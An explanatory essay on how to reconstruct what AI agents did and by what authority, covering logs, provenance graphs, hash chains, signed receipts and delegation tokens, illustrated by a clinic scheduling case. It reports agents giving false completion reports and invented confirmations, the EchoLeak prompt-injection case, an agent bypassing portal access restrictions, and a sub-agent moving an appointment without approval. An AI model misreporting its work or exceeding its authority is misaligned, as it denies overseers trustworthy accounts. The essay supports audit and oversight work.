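# Reconstructing what an AI agent did, why it did it and what authority permitted it

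## What a faithful account of an agent's conduct contains

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, book travel and keep calendars, often on behalf of people who do not watch each step. When an agent's action harms or puzzles someone, that person tends to ask what happened, why, and who allowed it, as they would about an employee's conduct. The agent can answer these questions fluently, but its answers are more output from the same model, so people need other evidence to determine whether they are true.

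### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and puts out text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, handles everything else. The harness assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool results so far. The model may then write out reasoning, called its chain of thought, followed by a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or use a service, for example to move a calendar entry. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This loop continues until the model writes a closing message instead of another call. A tool call can also start a second agent, called a sub-agent, which runs its own loop and returns a result to the first.

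Faults can arise anywhere in this arrangement. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that a coding agent may leave a bug in place because it never received all the error messages from the terminal. In that case, the model may have worked as well as its input allowed.

A transcript is the stored sequence of inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results from one run. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a booking.

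### A moved appointment

Suppose a clinic uses an agent for scheduling. A receptionist asks the agent to fit Ms A in this week. The agent reads a note that marks her as urgent, and its sub-agent moves Mr B's confirmed appointment and e-mails him about the change. The agent's credential allows it to change the calendar, but clinic policy requires a member of staff to give approval before a confirmed appointment is moved.

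Mr B asks what happened, why, and who allowed it. The true reason is Ms A's illness, which the clinic may not be free to tell him about.

### The log, the explanation and the account

A log is a collection of records, which are entries made at or near the time of an event. The clinic's logs might include the calendar's change history, the mail server's list of sent messages and the agent's transcript. An explanation is a statement of reasons, which the agent will write for anyone who asks. An account is a statement, built from records and other evidence, of what happened, why it happened and what authority permitted it.

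Accountability also requires someone to receive the account. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in holding that an actor must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require correction. A log can be evidence before such a forum, but a clinic that keeps excellent logs and never replies to Mr B has not accounted for its conduct.

An account of an agent's conduct needs more than the agent's own closing message, which several recent experiments found to be often misleading. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents with a set of files to review left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention what was left unread. *From Confident Closing to Silent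 Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where the final state of a database determines success. In 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, the agent declared the task done when the database showed it was not. Language models used as judges often missed these failures because they took confident closing language as evidence of success. These rates come from test tasks and are a poor guide to how often a clinic's agent would err, but they are high enough that a closing message cannot be treated as proof.

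A false report can also make other records misleading. One agent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) described a reservation page that it had never captured, then created two real calendar events with a "confirmed" status. Anyone who later checked the calendar would have found what looked like independent corroboration, although the events were based only on the agent's unsupported description. Another agent in the same tests wrote in an e-mail that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment.

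### What, why and by what authority

To establish what an agent did, an investigator needs records of events, and at least some of them must come from a party other than the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this. Suppose an agent has valid permission to send messages *a* and *b* but not *c*. In one case it sends only *a* and *b*. In another it sends all three but leaves *c* out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no rule applied to the log alone can show whether a violation occurred.

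The remedy is to compare the log, in both directions, with a record that the agent does not write. Checking each log entry against the outside record tests whether the event occurred, and checking each outside entry against the log tests whether the log is missing anything. In one state of the paper's worked case, the agent's log holds three e-mails and the mail gateway holds four. For Mr B, the calendar's change history and the mail server can serve as the outside record.

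Explaining why an agent acted requires evidence about causes, which even a complete record of events may not provide. For example, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak meant that a malicious e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private data. Public advisories described what happened but, according to Ezell and colleagues, left out the information needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, and each failure would need a different fix.

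Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a cause by the difference it makes. The causal contribution of a party *p* to a harm *ω* in a run *τ* is

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with *p*'s relevant decisions removed or neutralised and other conditions held fixed where that is meaningful. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Mr B loses his slot in 90 of 100 runs like the real one, and in 20 of 100 runs without the urgent note. The contribution of whoever wrote the note is then 0.7. Without the receptionist's request no appointment moves at all, so the receptionist's contribution is 0.9. The two figures overlap, since most of the moves depend on both people, and they are therefore not shares of blame. Hu and colleagues make responsibility depend on foreseeability as well: the receptionist contributed heavily,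 but may have had no reason to expect that another patient would lose a place. They also concede that nobody can observe κ directly. Investigators have to approximate it from traces, permission records and reruns.

Showing that an agent had authority requires a different set of facts. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a bare action log, which records that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the system permitted it. Such a log cannot establish that delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. That requires evidence that someone had granted the authority, that nobody had revoked it, and that the action fell within its limits and period of validity.

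In the clinic, the calendar accepted the change because the credential's scope, the set of operations it technically permits, includes calendar changes. An entry reading "permitted" shows only that the credential covered the operation. The approval rule is in a policy document, so an account needs the version in force that day and evidence that a member of staff approved this particular move. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* observes that agents often record their own approvals, so the agent's own note that it had obtained approval would not be enough. Infosecurity Magazine carried a similar recommendation for security teams, that a separate policy layer should make and record each authorisation decision instead of leaving it to the model's reasoning.

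Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The clinic could have an accurate record that Mr B's appointment moved without knowing whether the cause was an urgent patient, a double booking, or a malicious instruction hidden in a file. If it proved that Ms A's illness was the cause, it would have shown a good reason for the move, but not that anyone had approved it. A signed approval is evidence of permission, but the sub-agent might still have moved the wrong patient.

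### When an account is good enough

An account should accurately describe the events and their causes, and it should be complete enough to answer the question. Mr B does not need every tool call. But if the clinic told him only that its scheduling system was authorised to change the calendar, and left out the approval rule, he would be misinformed even though the statement was true.

The account should be attributable, so that a reader can trace each action to a particular agent and from there to a person or organisation that answers for it. Shared accounts and borrowed logins make this difficult. If the clinic's sub-agent used the receptionist's login, the calendar's history would show the receptionist's name.

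Finally, someone who distrusts the agent should be able to check the account. *Right to History* (2026) distinguishes between knowing what happened, proving it to third parties and verifying that actions stayed within authorised bounds. In its review of existing agent software, developers had built tools to set limits and pause for approval, but had neglected records that an outsider could verify. Mr B could also reasonably suspect the clinic of altering its account to look better, in which case a log that the clinic can edit will not reassure him.

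All of these tests guard against an account that merely sounds right. Research on explaining language models distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. A plausible explanation may not be faithful at all. For example, developers can train a component to write explanations by showing it examples that people wrote, but nothing in that training ties the text to the decision it is meant to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

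The clinic's agent might write to Mr B that it had to "rebalance this week's schedule". Most patients would accept that without asking more, whereas an obviously poor explanation would have prompted another question.

When applied to a whole account rather than an explanation, "faithful" means matching what happened or what caused it. Nobody can directly test whether an account has the causes right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers judge faithfulness by proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The chain of thought does not remove the problem, since it does not always match the computation behind the action. An honest account may therefore be firm about whether the appointment was moved and whether the move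 was approved, but more tentative about the reason.

### Who asks, and what they need

How much an account must contain depends on who will use it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists the needs of developers, operators, auditors, users and affected third parties, and Ezell and colleagues describe what an incident investigator has to see. The table adapts both to the clinic.

| Who asks | In the clinic | What they need |
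|---|---|---|
| Principal (the person or organisation for whom the agent acts) | The clinic, through its receptionist | The actions that matter, and what staff can still change |
| Operator (whoever runs the agent) | IT staff or an outside supplier | Current warning signs, and whether anyone has escalated the case |
| Affected person (someone whose interests or data the action touches) | Mr B, and also Ms A | The action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation, a route to correction |
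| Investigator | Whoever has to find the cause | Activity logs, system documentation and change history, details of each tool and its state |
| Regulator | A health or data protection authority | The chain of events, policy versions, permissions and retained decisions |

One document will rarely serve all these people. A full transcript may expose private data, and a short summary may omit what Mr B would need to contest the decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends separate views for separate readers, each tied to the same action identifier and source record, so that readers with different versions can at least confirm that they are discussing the same event.

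The timing of notice also matters, because an affected party cannot ask for an account of something it does not know about. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal and reached non-public files on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency concerned, received notice on 10 September, twelve weeks later.

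### From robot black boxes to auditable agents

The idea of building machines to record this kind of evidence came from robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and internal status data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) envisaged robots whose designers had written their ethical rules in readable code. The recorder would keep the sequence of internal states in the ethical reasoning module, and an investigator could use it to discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This method can't be applied directly to language models, because they have no separate module of readable ethical rules to record.

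Even for robots, the recorder was only part of an investigation. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her assistance robot raises no alarm. The recorder's data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensor hub and that its own sensors produced errors, but they contain no entry for the fall. Investigators learn from an interview that a cleaner had repeatedly used disinfectant wipes on the robot, which probably caused the sensor errors. The proposed method also tests each supposed cause by asking whether the effect would have followed without it.

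*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then proposed a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's operation. The format requires the name and contact details of a responsible person. A field for the robot's decision and its reason is optional, and there is no field for a grant of authority. The lack of an authority field is a serious gap for an agent that rearranges one person's week at another's request, though it may be tolerable for a robot that fetches drinks for the person in front of it.

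By 2026 the idea had become a general principle for AI agents. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The auditability principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, and the organisations that deploy agents should make those logs tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect later changes. A separate principle of traceable identity covers authority, and a principle of legibility covers the reasons for a decision. Mr B is not obviously an authorised party, so the auditability principle may not cover him, but the legibility principle does extend to affected people outside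 the organisation.

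## Recording actions in a form the agent cannot rewrite

How reliable a log is depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it since. When the clinic's sub-agent moves Mr B's appointment, the model may describe the move in a note or closing message, the harness may store the tool call when sending it, and the calendar service may log the change when making it.

### What each place can record

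The model's own description is the weakest of these, and agents misreport their work outside test tasks too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites results from Tang and colleagues, who found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in 20,574 coding-agent sessions. Because that is a share of episodes rather than sessions, it does not show how often an ordinary session contains a false report.

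The harness can keep a better record because it is the only component through which the whole transcript passes. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the agent that invented a reservation page also claimed that, after it clicked a Pay button, it saw a dialog confirming the payment. The stored tool result exposed this claim as false because it contained no such dialog.

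Even so, a harness log may not match what ran. A shell call, which is a command that an agent sends to a computer's command line, passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the program that carries it out, and any of them can alter it without notice. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 47,828 shell calls from real working sessions. The command-line tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases.

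An investigator who has only the call the model wrote may blame the wrong component. Yang and colleagues applied a method that classifies failures from the transcript. It attributed 95.1% of the failures in real use to the model, but the path between the model and the program had caused more than half of them. A well-designed harness would log both the call the model wrote and the command the computer executed.

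Most commercial monitoring products collect an agent's traces inside the agent's own process or elsewhere on the operator's systems. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that a compromised agent could then alter its own traces, and that an operator with something to hide could rewrite them before the agent's owner reads them.

The calendar service carries out the request after all the intermediate steps, so its entry describes the change that took effect, regardless of what the model intended or the agent later reported. The agent also cannot rewrite that entry unless someone has given it administrative access to the calendar's logs. The calendar's change history is therefore better evidence of the move than anything the agent writes about it.

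However, the calendar service receives only a request to change one entry, so its record omits the receptionist's instruction, the note about Ms A and the e-mail that left through another server. Some actions never reach an outside service. If an agent deletes a file on the machine where it runs, the operating system is the nearest independent recorder. Linux can log each request to open or write a file, but *Right to History* points out that such a log doesn't connect those requests to an agent's task, and that a user with full administrative rights can edit it silently.

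How much a service's record proves also depends on whose account is in doubt. If the clinic runs the calendar on its own server, the change history can be used to check the agent's account but not the clinic's. The copy of the e-mail in Mr B's own inbox would be better evidence for him, since neither the clinic nor the agent can edit it.

Agreement between logs written by separate systems is stronger evidence than any single log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a constructed teaching example. An agent's log records an e-mail with an attachment and the permission under which the agent sent it. The server that issues permissions logged a user's approval for the same recipient and attachment at 10:02:11. The mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15 and identified the attachment by a fingerprint it had computed itself. Someone would have to alter all three logs consistently to fake this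 e-mail's history.

### Linking the records

Three logs help only if a reader can tell which entries belong together. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a method for matching them. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft is an individual submission, and its field names are placeholders.

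In one motivating case, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Each company may have logged its own step, but the user can't work out which of the three agents made the mistake, so they don't know whom to ask for a refund.

In the proposed architecture, each participant records its own behaviour, with no central observer. Software on the user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent records its decisions, actions and delegations, and the services record what they executed. An audit store then collects the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the store to be separate from the agent, because an agent that records itself can't give a third party proof that the agent could not later deny. They also describe an arrangement that needs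 fewer resources, in which each agent runs its own store and sends copies to the agents it deals with, but this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent.

Every record has its own identifier and two others that link it to related records. The trace identifier is the same in all records that stem from one user request. The parent identifier refers to the earlier event that led to this one. Software passes both along with each request, either in the header of a web request or inside the access token, the credential that the agent presents to a service. Putting them in the token is safer if the issuer has signed it, because the agent then cannot change the identifiers without invalidating the signature.

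The clinic's case could produce five records, all with the same trace identifier. The times below are invented.

| Record | Parent | Time | Written by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 09:14:02 | Front-desk software | The receptionist asks the agent to fit Ms A in this week |
| 2 | 1 | 09:14:09 | Patient record system | The agent reads a note that marks Ms A as urgent |
| 3 | 2 | 09:14:15 | Harness | The agent hands the rescheduling to its sub-agent |
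| 4 | 3 | 09:14:21 | Calendar service | The sub-agent moves Mr B's confirmed appointment |
| 5 | 3 | 09:14:24 | Mail server | The sub-agent e-mails Mr B about the change |

An investigator who starts from Mr B's complaint would find record 4 in the calendar's history. Its trace identifier brings up the other four records, and the parent identifiers lead back from the move to the delegation, then to the note and then to the receptionist. Records 4 and 5 have the same parent, so the move and the e-mail both resulted from the same delegation. Each record would also include the actor, the person for whom it acted and the permission in force.

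These links do not show why Mr B lost his slot. Record 2 is the parent of record 3 because the agent read the note just before it delegated the task. The agent might have moved Mr B even if the note had said nothing about urgency.

The links also fail if any participant drops the identifiers. If the calendar service discarded the trace identifier, its entry would survive, but the investigator would have to match it to the other records by time and login, and could easily match it wrongly if several agents shared an account. In the worked case in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, one e-mail lacks its linking identifier, and a storage migration has destroyed the permission server's log for that hour. An auditor cannot establish from the remaining records whether anyone had approved the e-mail, so the verdict is "undecidable". The guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety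 Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for preventing such gaps.

The draft is inconsistent about where action records are generated, which affects how strong they are as evidence. According to its overview, the agent generates them, but its later definition places them at the boundary where the action took effect. If the agent generated them, record 4 would be the sub-agent's own statement that it had moved the appointment. The table follows the later definition, which gives an investigator much more to rely on.

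### Tracing data as well as events

A parent identifier points to a single earlier event, but an action often draws on several pieces of information. The decision to move Mr B may have depended on the receptionist's request, the note, the list of free slots and the developer's standing instructions. A provenance graph can represent all of these dependencies, because it links data to the processes that used or produced them.

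Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) designed such a graph for AI agents in *PROV-AGENT*. They extended a World Wide Web Consortium standard that describes the history of data in terms of entities (the data), activities (the processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). They added items for prompts, individual model calls, the model's responses and tool executions. In the clinic, one item would represent the model call that chose which appointment to move. It would link to the prompt, which contained the note, and to the model's response. The tool execution that changed the calendar would link back to the model call.

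People can follow the graph in either direction. Going backwards from the moved appointment, they would find every input the model had when it chose Mr B. They could also start from the urgent note and list everything that happened downstream of it. That list would be useful if the clinic discovered that someone had attached the note to the wrong patient, since other appointments might have moved because of it.

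Souza and colleagues capture this information by adding a short marker to the code of each tool and wrapping the software that calls the model. The recording therefore happens in the harness and has the weaknesses described above. They tried the method on a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where an agent helps to control a metal 3D printer by choosing a setting for each layer. Each choice informs the next, so one mistake could spread through a print of thousands of layers. They call the evaluation preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. Their graph is mainly meant to help scientists find errors in their own workflows, whereas the IETF draft is for organisations that may not trust one another.

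Investigators will also need facts from outside the run. Besides system documentation and change logs, Ezell and colleagues call for the version of each tool, any errors that occurred, how the agent obtained access to the tool, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction. In the clinic's case, the state of the calendar could establish where the fault lay. If a display error had made Mr B's confirmed appointment look provisional, even a well-designed agent could have moved it in good faith.

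Even logs that an agent cannot rewrite may be deleted before anyone needs them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. This only works if someone notices the incident before the initial period ends. Services Australia received notice twelve weeks after an agent reached its files, when a 30-day log would already have been deleted.

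### Why a rerun cannot replace the stored run

Running the agent again after a patient complains might not reproduce what it did, so the clinic cannot rely on this to save storage. Much ordinary software gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, but a language model may not. It computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a less likely option, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices.

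Fixing both settings makes runs more alike but doesn't guarantee a match, because small rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. One different word can lead to a different tool call. The result of that call becomes part of the model's next input, so two runs that began identically can end very differently.

The agent's surroundings change too. A rerun the next day would start from a calendar in which Mr B had already lost his slot, and by then someone might have edited the note about Ms A or the supplier might have replaced the model. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask for the complete inputs, exact model version, runtime settings and same runtime environment before anyone tries to reconstruct an incident.

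Reruns are useful for testing causes, but only the stored inputs and outputs can show what originally happened. The stored inputs also improve the reruns, because an investigator can give the model exactly the input it had at the step being investigated.

### Hash chains

Whoever controls a log could change a record after it is written. Tamper-evident logs use hash functions to expose such changes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always give the same value, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 value.

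In a hash chain, the hash for each record also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the *i*-th record, H is the hash function, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The clinic's five records give five hashes. Suppose someone later edits record 4 to say that the receptionist, not the sub-agent, moved the appointment. A reader who recomputes the chain will get a different h₄, and also a different h₅, because h₅ is calculated from h₄. The first mismatch with the stored hashes is at record 4, so the reader knows where to look.

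An editor with control of the whole file can get around this by recomputing h₄ and h₅ after making the change. The chain will then be valid but describe something that did not happen. Removing record 5 is even easier, because the first four records form a valid chain without it. A reader can detect these changes only by comparing the log with a copy of h₅ that the editor could not reach. If the clinic had sent just h₅ to an outside auditor on the evening of the move, the auditor could have detected any later change to the five records.

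*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a logging format for agents based on such a chain. The draft is dated March 2026 and expires on 29 September 2026. Each record contains the hash of the complete previous record. The format prescribes one exact way to write a record before hashing it, because the same data with a different field order or spacing would have a different hash. After a crash, the agent has to add an entry documenting the gap. The closing entry contains a hash for the whole session and should state the number of records. Sharif recommends keeping the session hash in a separate system.

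In this format the agent produces the trail, and the optional signatures use the agent's own key. The chain therefore protects the agent's account from later changes by others, but doesn't provide an independent check on it. For privacy, the format also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and stores their hashes instead. A hash can confirm that a saved transcript is the original, but nobody can recover the transcript from it, so the clinic would have to keep the full inputs somewhere else.

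### Merkle trees

A chain is an awkward way to prove that a log contains a particular record. Suppose the clinic's log had a million records and Mr B wanted proof that record 4 was among them. With the formula above, he would need every later record to recompute the chain up to its final hash, and most of those records would concern other patients.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the software hashes each one to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then computes *e* = H(*a*, *b*) and *f* = H(*c*, *d*), and finally the root, H(*e*, *f*). To prove that the third record is in the log, the clinic provides that record with *d* and *e*. The reader hashes the record to get *c*, combines *c* with *d* to get *f*, combines *e* with *f*, and checks that the result equals the root obtained earlier from the clinic or a third party.

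The proof for four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Proving that a record is in a log of about a million (2²⁰) therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The clinic does not have to share any of the other records.

A second kind of proof, also short, shows that the current log begins with an unchanged copy of an older version. An auditor who kept last month's root can use this proof to check that the clinic has only added records since then.

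### Signatures, public logs and attestation

Hashes show whether data have changed, but not who wrote them. To show who wrote them, the writer adds a digital signature computed with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. An investigator then needs to know who holds the private key.

Figuera reviews several schemes for signing records of agents' actions and finds that the signer is often on the operator's side. The signer is the agent's platform in one scheme, a separate program running next to the agent in another, and a gateway for the operator's outgoing traffic in a third. A dishonest operator could sign a false record in any of these schemes. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the agent's call sign instead, since it observes the request directly and is independent of the operator.

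In this proposal, called Sello, the agent presents an access token that contains an encryption key belonging to the agent's owner. The service verifies the token and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a public log where the owner can find it. An attacker who controlled both the agent and its operator could not forge a receipt without the service's key. Sello would suit a clinic that distrusts the company running its agent. It would help Mr B less, because only the clinic could decrypt the receipts.

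The keeper of a private log could maintain two versions, each with valid hashes and signatures, and show one to the clinic and the other to a regulator. A public transparency log makes this detectable by publishing its roots so that readers can compare them, and independent witnesses may also sign each root. The public log also provides a time that the service does not control. Someone who stole the service's key could backdate receipts to before the theft, but the log would show when they arrived.

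Remote attestation provides evidence about the software that made the record. In the stronger forms, a protected part of the computer measures the running program and signs the result, so someone elsewhere can check that the recorder was the expected program in the expected configuration. In the weakest form, the agent or service only vouches for itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that attestation addresses whether a record is authentic, while a transparency log addresses whether it existed as claimed. They treat both as optional and allow a system to combine them.

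### The measured cost

These methods appear to take little computing time. *Right to History* reports tests of PunkGo, a program that keeps a Merkle tree of agents' actions on a personal computer. The median time to process and record an action was 0.7 milliseconds for a read and about 1.3 milliseconds for actions that created, changed or executed something. The program handled roughly 400 actions a second. A language model often needs seconds to produce its next step, so a user would probably not notice the added delay.

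In a log of 10,000 entries, the proof for one entry took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, exactly the size expected mathematically. Generating it took 19 milliseconds because the program first loaded every hash from storage. This inefficiency also made a planned test with 100,000 entries impractical. The developer ran all of these tests on a single desktop computer. In the tampering test, the developer altered one of five stored events, and the proof for that event then failed, as expected.

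People have much more experience with the underlying method from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that records billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Sharif estimates that a signed hash chain needs about 2 milliseconds per record, and 10 to 20 megabytes of storage a day for an agent that writes 10,000 records. The full inputs and outputs would probably need far more space, since each call to the model may include everything that came before it in the run.

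Persuading services to issue receipts may be harder than paying for the computing. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to do so. The clinic could ask its calendar supplier for signed records, but a small customer has little leverage.

### False entries and missing events

All of these methods protect a record after someone has written it, and they protect a false record just as well as a true one. In PunkGo, for example, an agent runs a command outside the recording program and then submits the result with hashes of the input and output. The program checks the submission's format, but not whether the command ran or produced that output. If an agent submitted an invented result, the log would preserve it and could be used to prove that nobody had altered it. This still has some value, because the agent's operator could not later deny that the agent had made the claim.

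An attacker with full administrative rights over the computer could stop PunkGo, change the stored events and build a new tree. *Right to History* leaves this case to future work with protected hardware and copies of the tree's root stored elsewhere.

These methods also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. PunkGo, by design, does not log requests it refuses. In one test, an agent made 20 attempts, and PunkGo blocked the five that exceeded the agent's permissions without logging them. This keeps refused requests from filling the permanent log, but an investigator would often want to know that an agent had tried five times to change something it had no right to change. Conventional security logs usually record failed attempts.

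Receipts from services have a similar gap, since a service can sign only for the calls that reach it. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the roles collude. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that even a log in which every entry is correct can mislead if the software applies an undeclared rule about which records concern the same thing. For example, a calendar might treat a moved appointment as a new one and so separate it from its history.

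Completeness therefore depends on where the recorder is. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires that any outside record used to check an agent's log be one that every relevant action must reach. The clinic's calendar nearly meets this requirement for appointments, provided nobody can change one by another route. The mail server is a less reliable check on messages. If the agent also has a web browser, it could write to a patient through an ordinary webmail account, and the clinic's server would have no record of the message.

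## Tracing the authority behind an action

Good records can show that the sub-agent moved Mr B's appointment at 09:14:21 without showing whether it had the authority to do so. Authority is hard to establish partly because people use the word "authorized" for several different facts.

### Four meanings of "authorized"

People may call an action authorized for any of four reasons, each of which needs different evidence: the system let it happen, the credential's scope covered it, the rules in force allowed it, or the principal intended it.

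| Meaning | Evidence | Mr B's appointment |
|---|---|---|
| The system let it happen | The calendar's change history | Yes |
| The credential's scope covered it | The credential and the operations it permitted at that moment | Yes |
| The rules in force allowed it | That day's policy and a record of staff approval | No, because nobody had approved the move |
| The principal meant it | The receptionist's request and her own explanation of it | Unclear |

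The calendar service could check the credential but not the approval rule. A system can also let through an action that no credential covers. The OpenAI agent that reached non-public files on an Australian government portal did so by bypassing the access restrictions, so reaching them was not evidence that it had permission.

The principal's intention is the hardest of these to establish. When the receptionist asked the agent to fit Ms A in this week, she may have assumed it would look for a free slot, or she may have been willing to move another patient. The clinic can ask her, but by then she will know the move led to a complaint. Her request also cannot replace the missing approval, because a person who approves a move needs to know which appointment will change, and she did not mention Mr B.

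### How authority passes along a chain

Delegation starts with rights that the principal already has. Suppose the receptionist may read patient notes, read and change the calendar, send e-mails and take payments for the clinic. The agent does not need to take payments, so its grant leaves them out. The agent then gives its sub-agent access to the calendar and e-mail, but not to the notes:

A₀ (receptionist) = {read notes, read calendar, change calendar, send e-mail, take payments}

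A₁ (agent) = {read notes, read calendar, change calendar, send e-mail}

A₂ (sub-agent) = {read calendar, change calendar, send e-mail}

Nobody can pass on a right they do not have, so each set must lie within the one before it:

Aₖ₊₁ ⊆ Aₖ

Investigators can use this as a check. If the sub-agent's credential allowed it to take payments, they would know that this permission had not come from the agent and that someone had made a mistake or found another source of access.

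The rule sets only an upper limit, so an agent that passes on all its permissions still satisfies it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that use cryptography to prevent further delegation from adding permissions. A model may still choose which of the available permissions to pass on. In the clinic, such a credential could guarantee that the sub-agent never takes payments, but the agent might still decide whether to withhold the notes.

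A valid grant is also not enough by itself, because the principal's rights and the rules can change after someone issues it. The effective authority at time *t* is the set of actions that all three allow:

E(t) = P(t) ∩ G(t) ∩ R(t)

At time t, P(t) is what the principal may do, G(t) is what the grant covers, and R(t) is what the rules permit. For a sub-agent, G(t) contains only the actions that every grant in the chain still covers. If the receptionist had left her job the evening before, P(t) would be empty, and the agent would no longer have authority to act on her behalf, even if its credential still worked.

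R(t) depends on events as well as the policy's text. The sub-agent could move a provisional appointment at any time, but it could move a confirmed one only after a staff member had approved the move. At 09:14:21, moving Mr B's appointment was within P(t) and G(t) but outside R(t), so it was outside the sub-agent's effective authority.

### Recording the chain in a token

Many online services already handle delegation through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to data held by another. For example, a traveller can let a calendar service read an itinerary from an airline. An authorization server issues the calendar service an access token, which the calendar service presents to the airline.

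In a chain of agents, one party must also exchange its token for another that suits the next party. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes the procedure, and the IETF published it as the standard RFC 8693 in 2020. In the clinic, the agent's software would send the authorization server a token identifying the receptionist, another identifying the sub-agent, and the requested scope and service. The server would check both tokens, apply its own policy and decide whether to issue a new one. An optional "may_act" entry in the receptionist's token can state in advance who is eligible to act for her.

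The main entries in the new token could look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "receptionist@clinic.example",
  "aud": "calendar",
  "scope": "calendar.read calendar.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "scheduling-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "scheduling-agent" }
  }
}
```

The top-level "sub" entry identifies the person on whose behalf the request is made, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. The outer "act" entry identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the previous actor. A longer chain would have more levels, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

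The nested entries record earlier actors but play no role in access decisions. Jones and colleagues require the service to consider only the token's top-level entries and the current actor, and describe earlier actors as "informational only". The calendar therefore could not use the identity of the agent one step back as a reason to refuse the sub-agent's request. An investigator may still use the nested entry to find that agent.

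The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the receptionist. The calendar then cannot distinguish the sub-agent from her, so an investigator who finds a person's name in a log should check which kind of token the system used.

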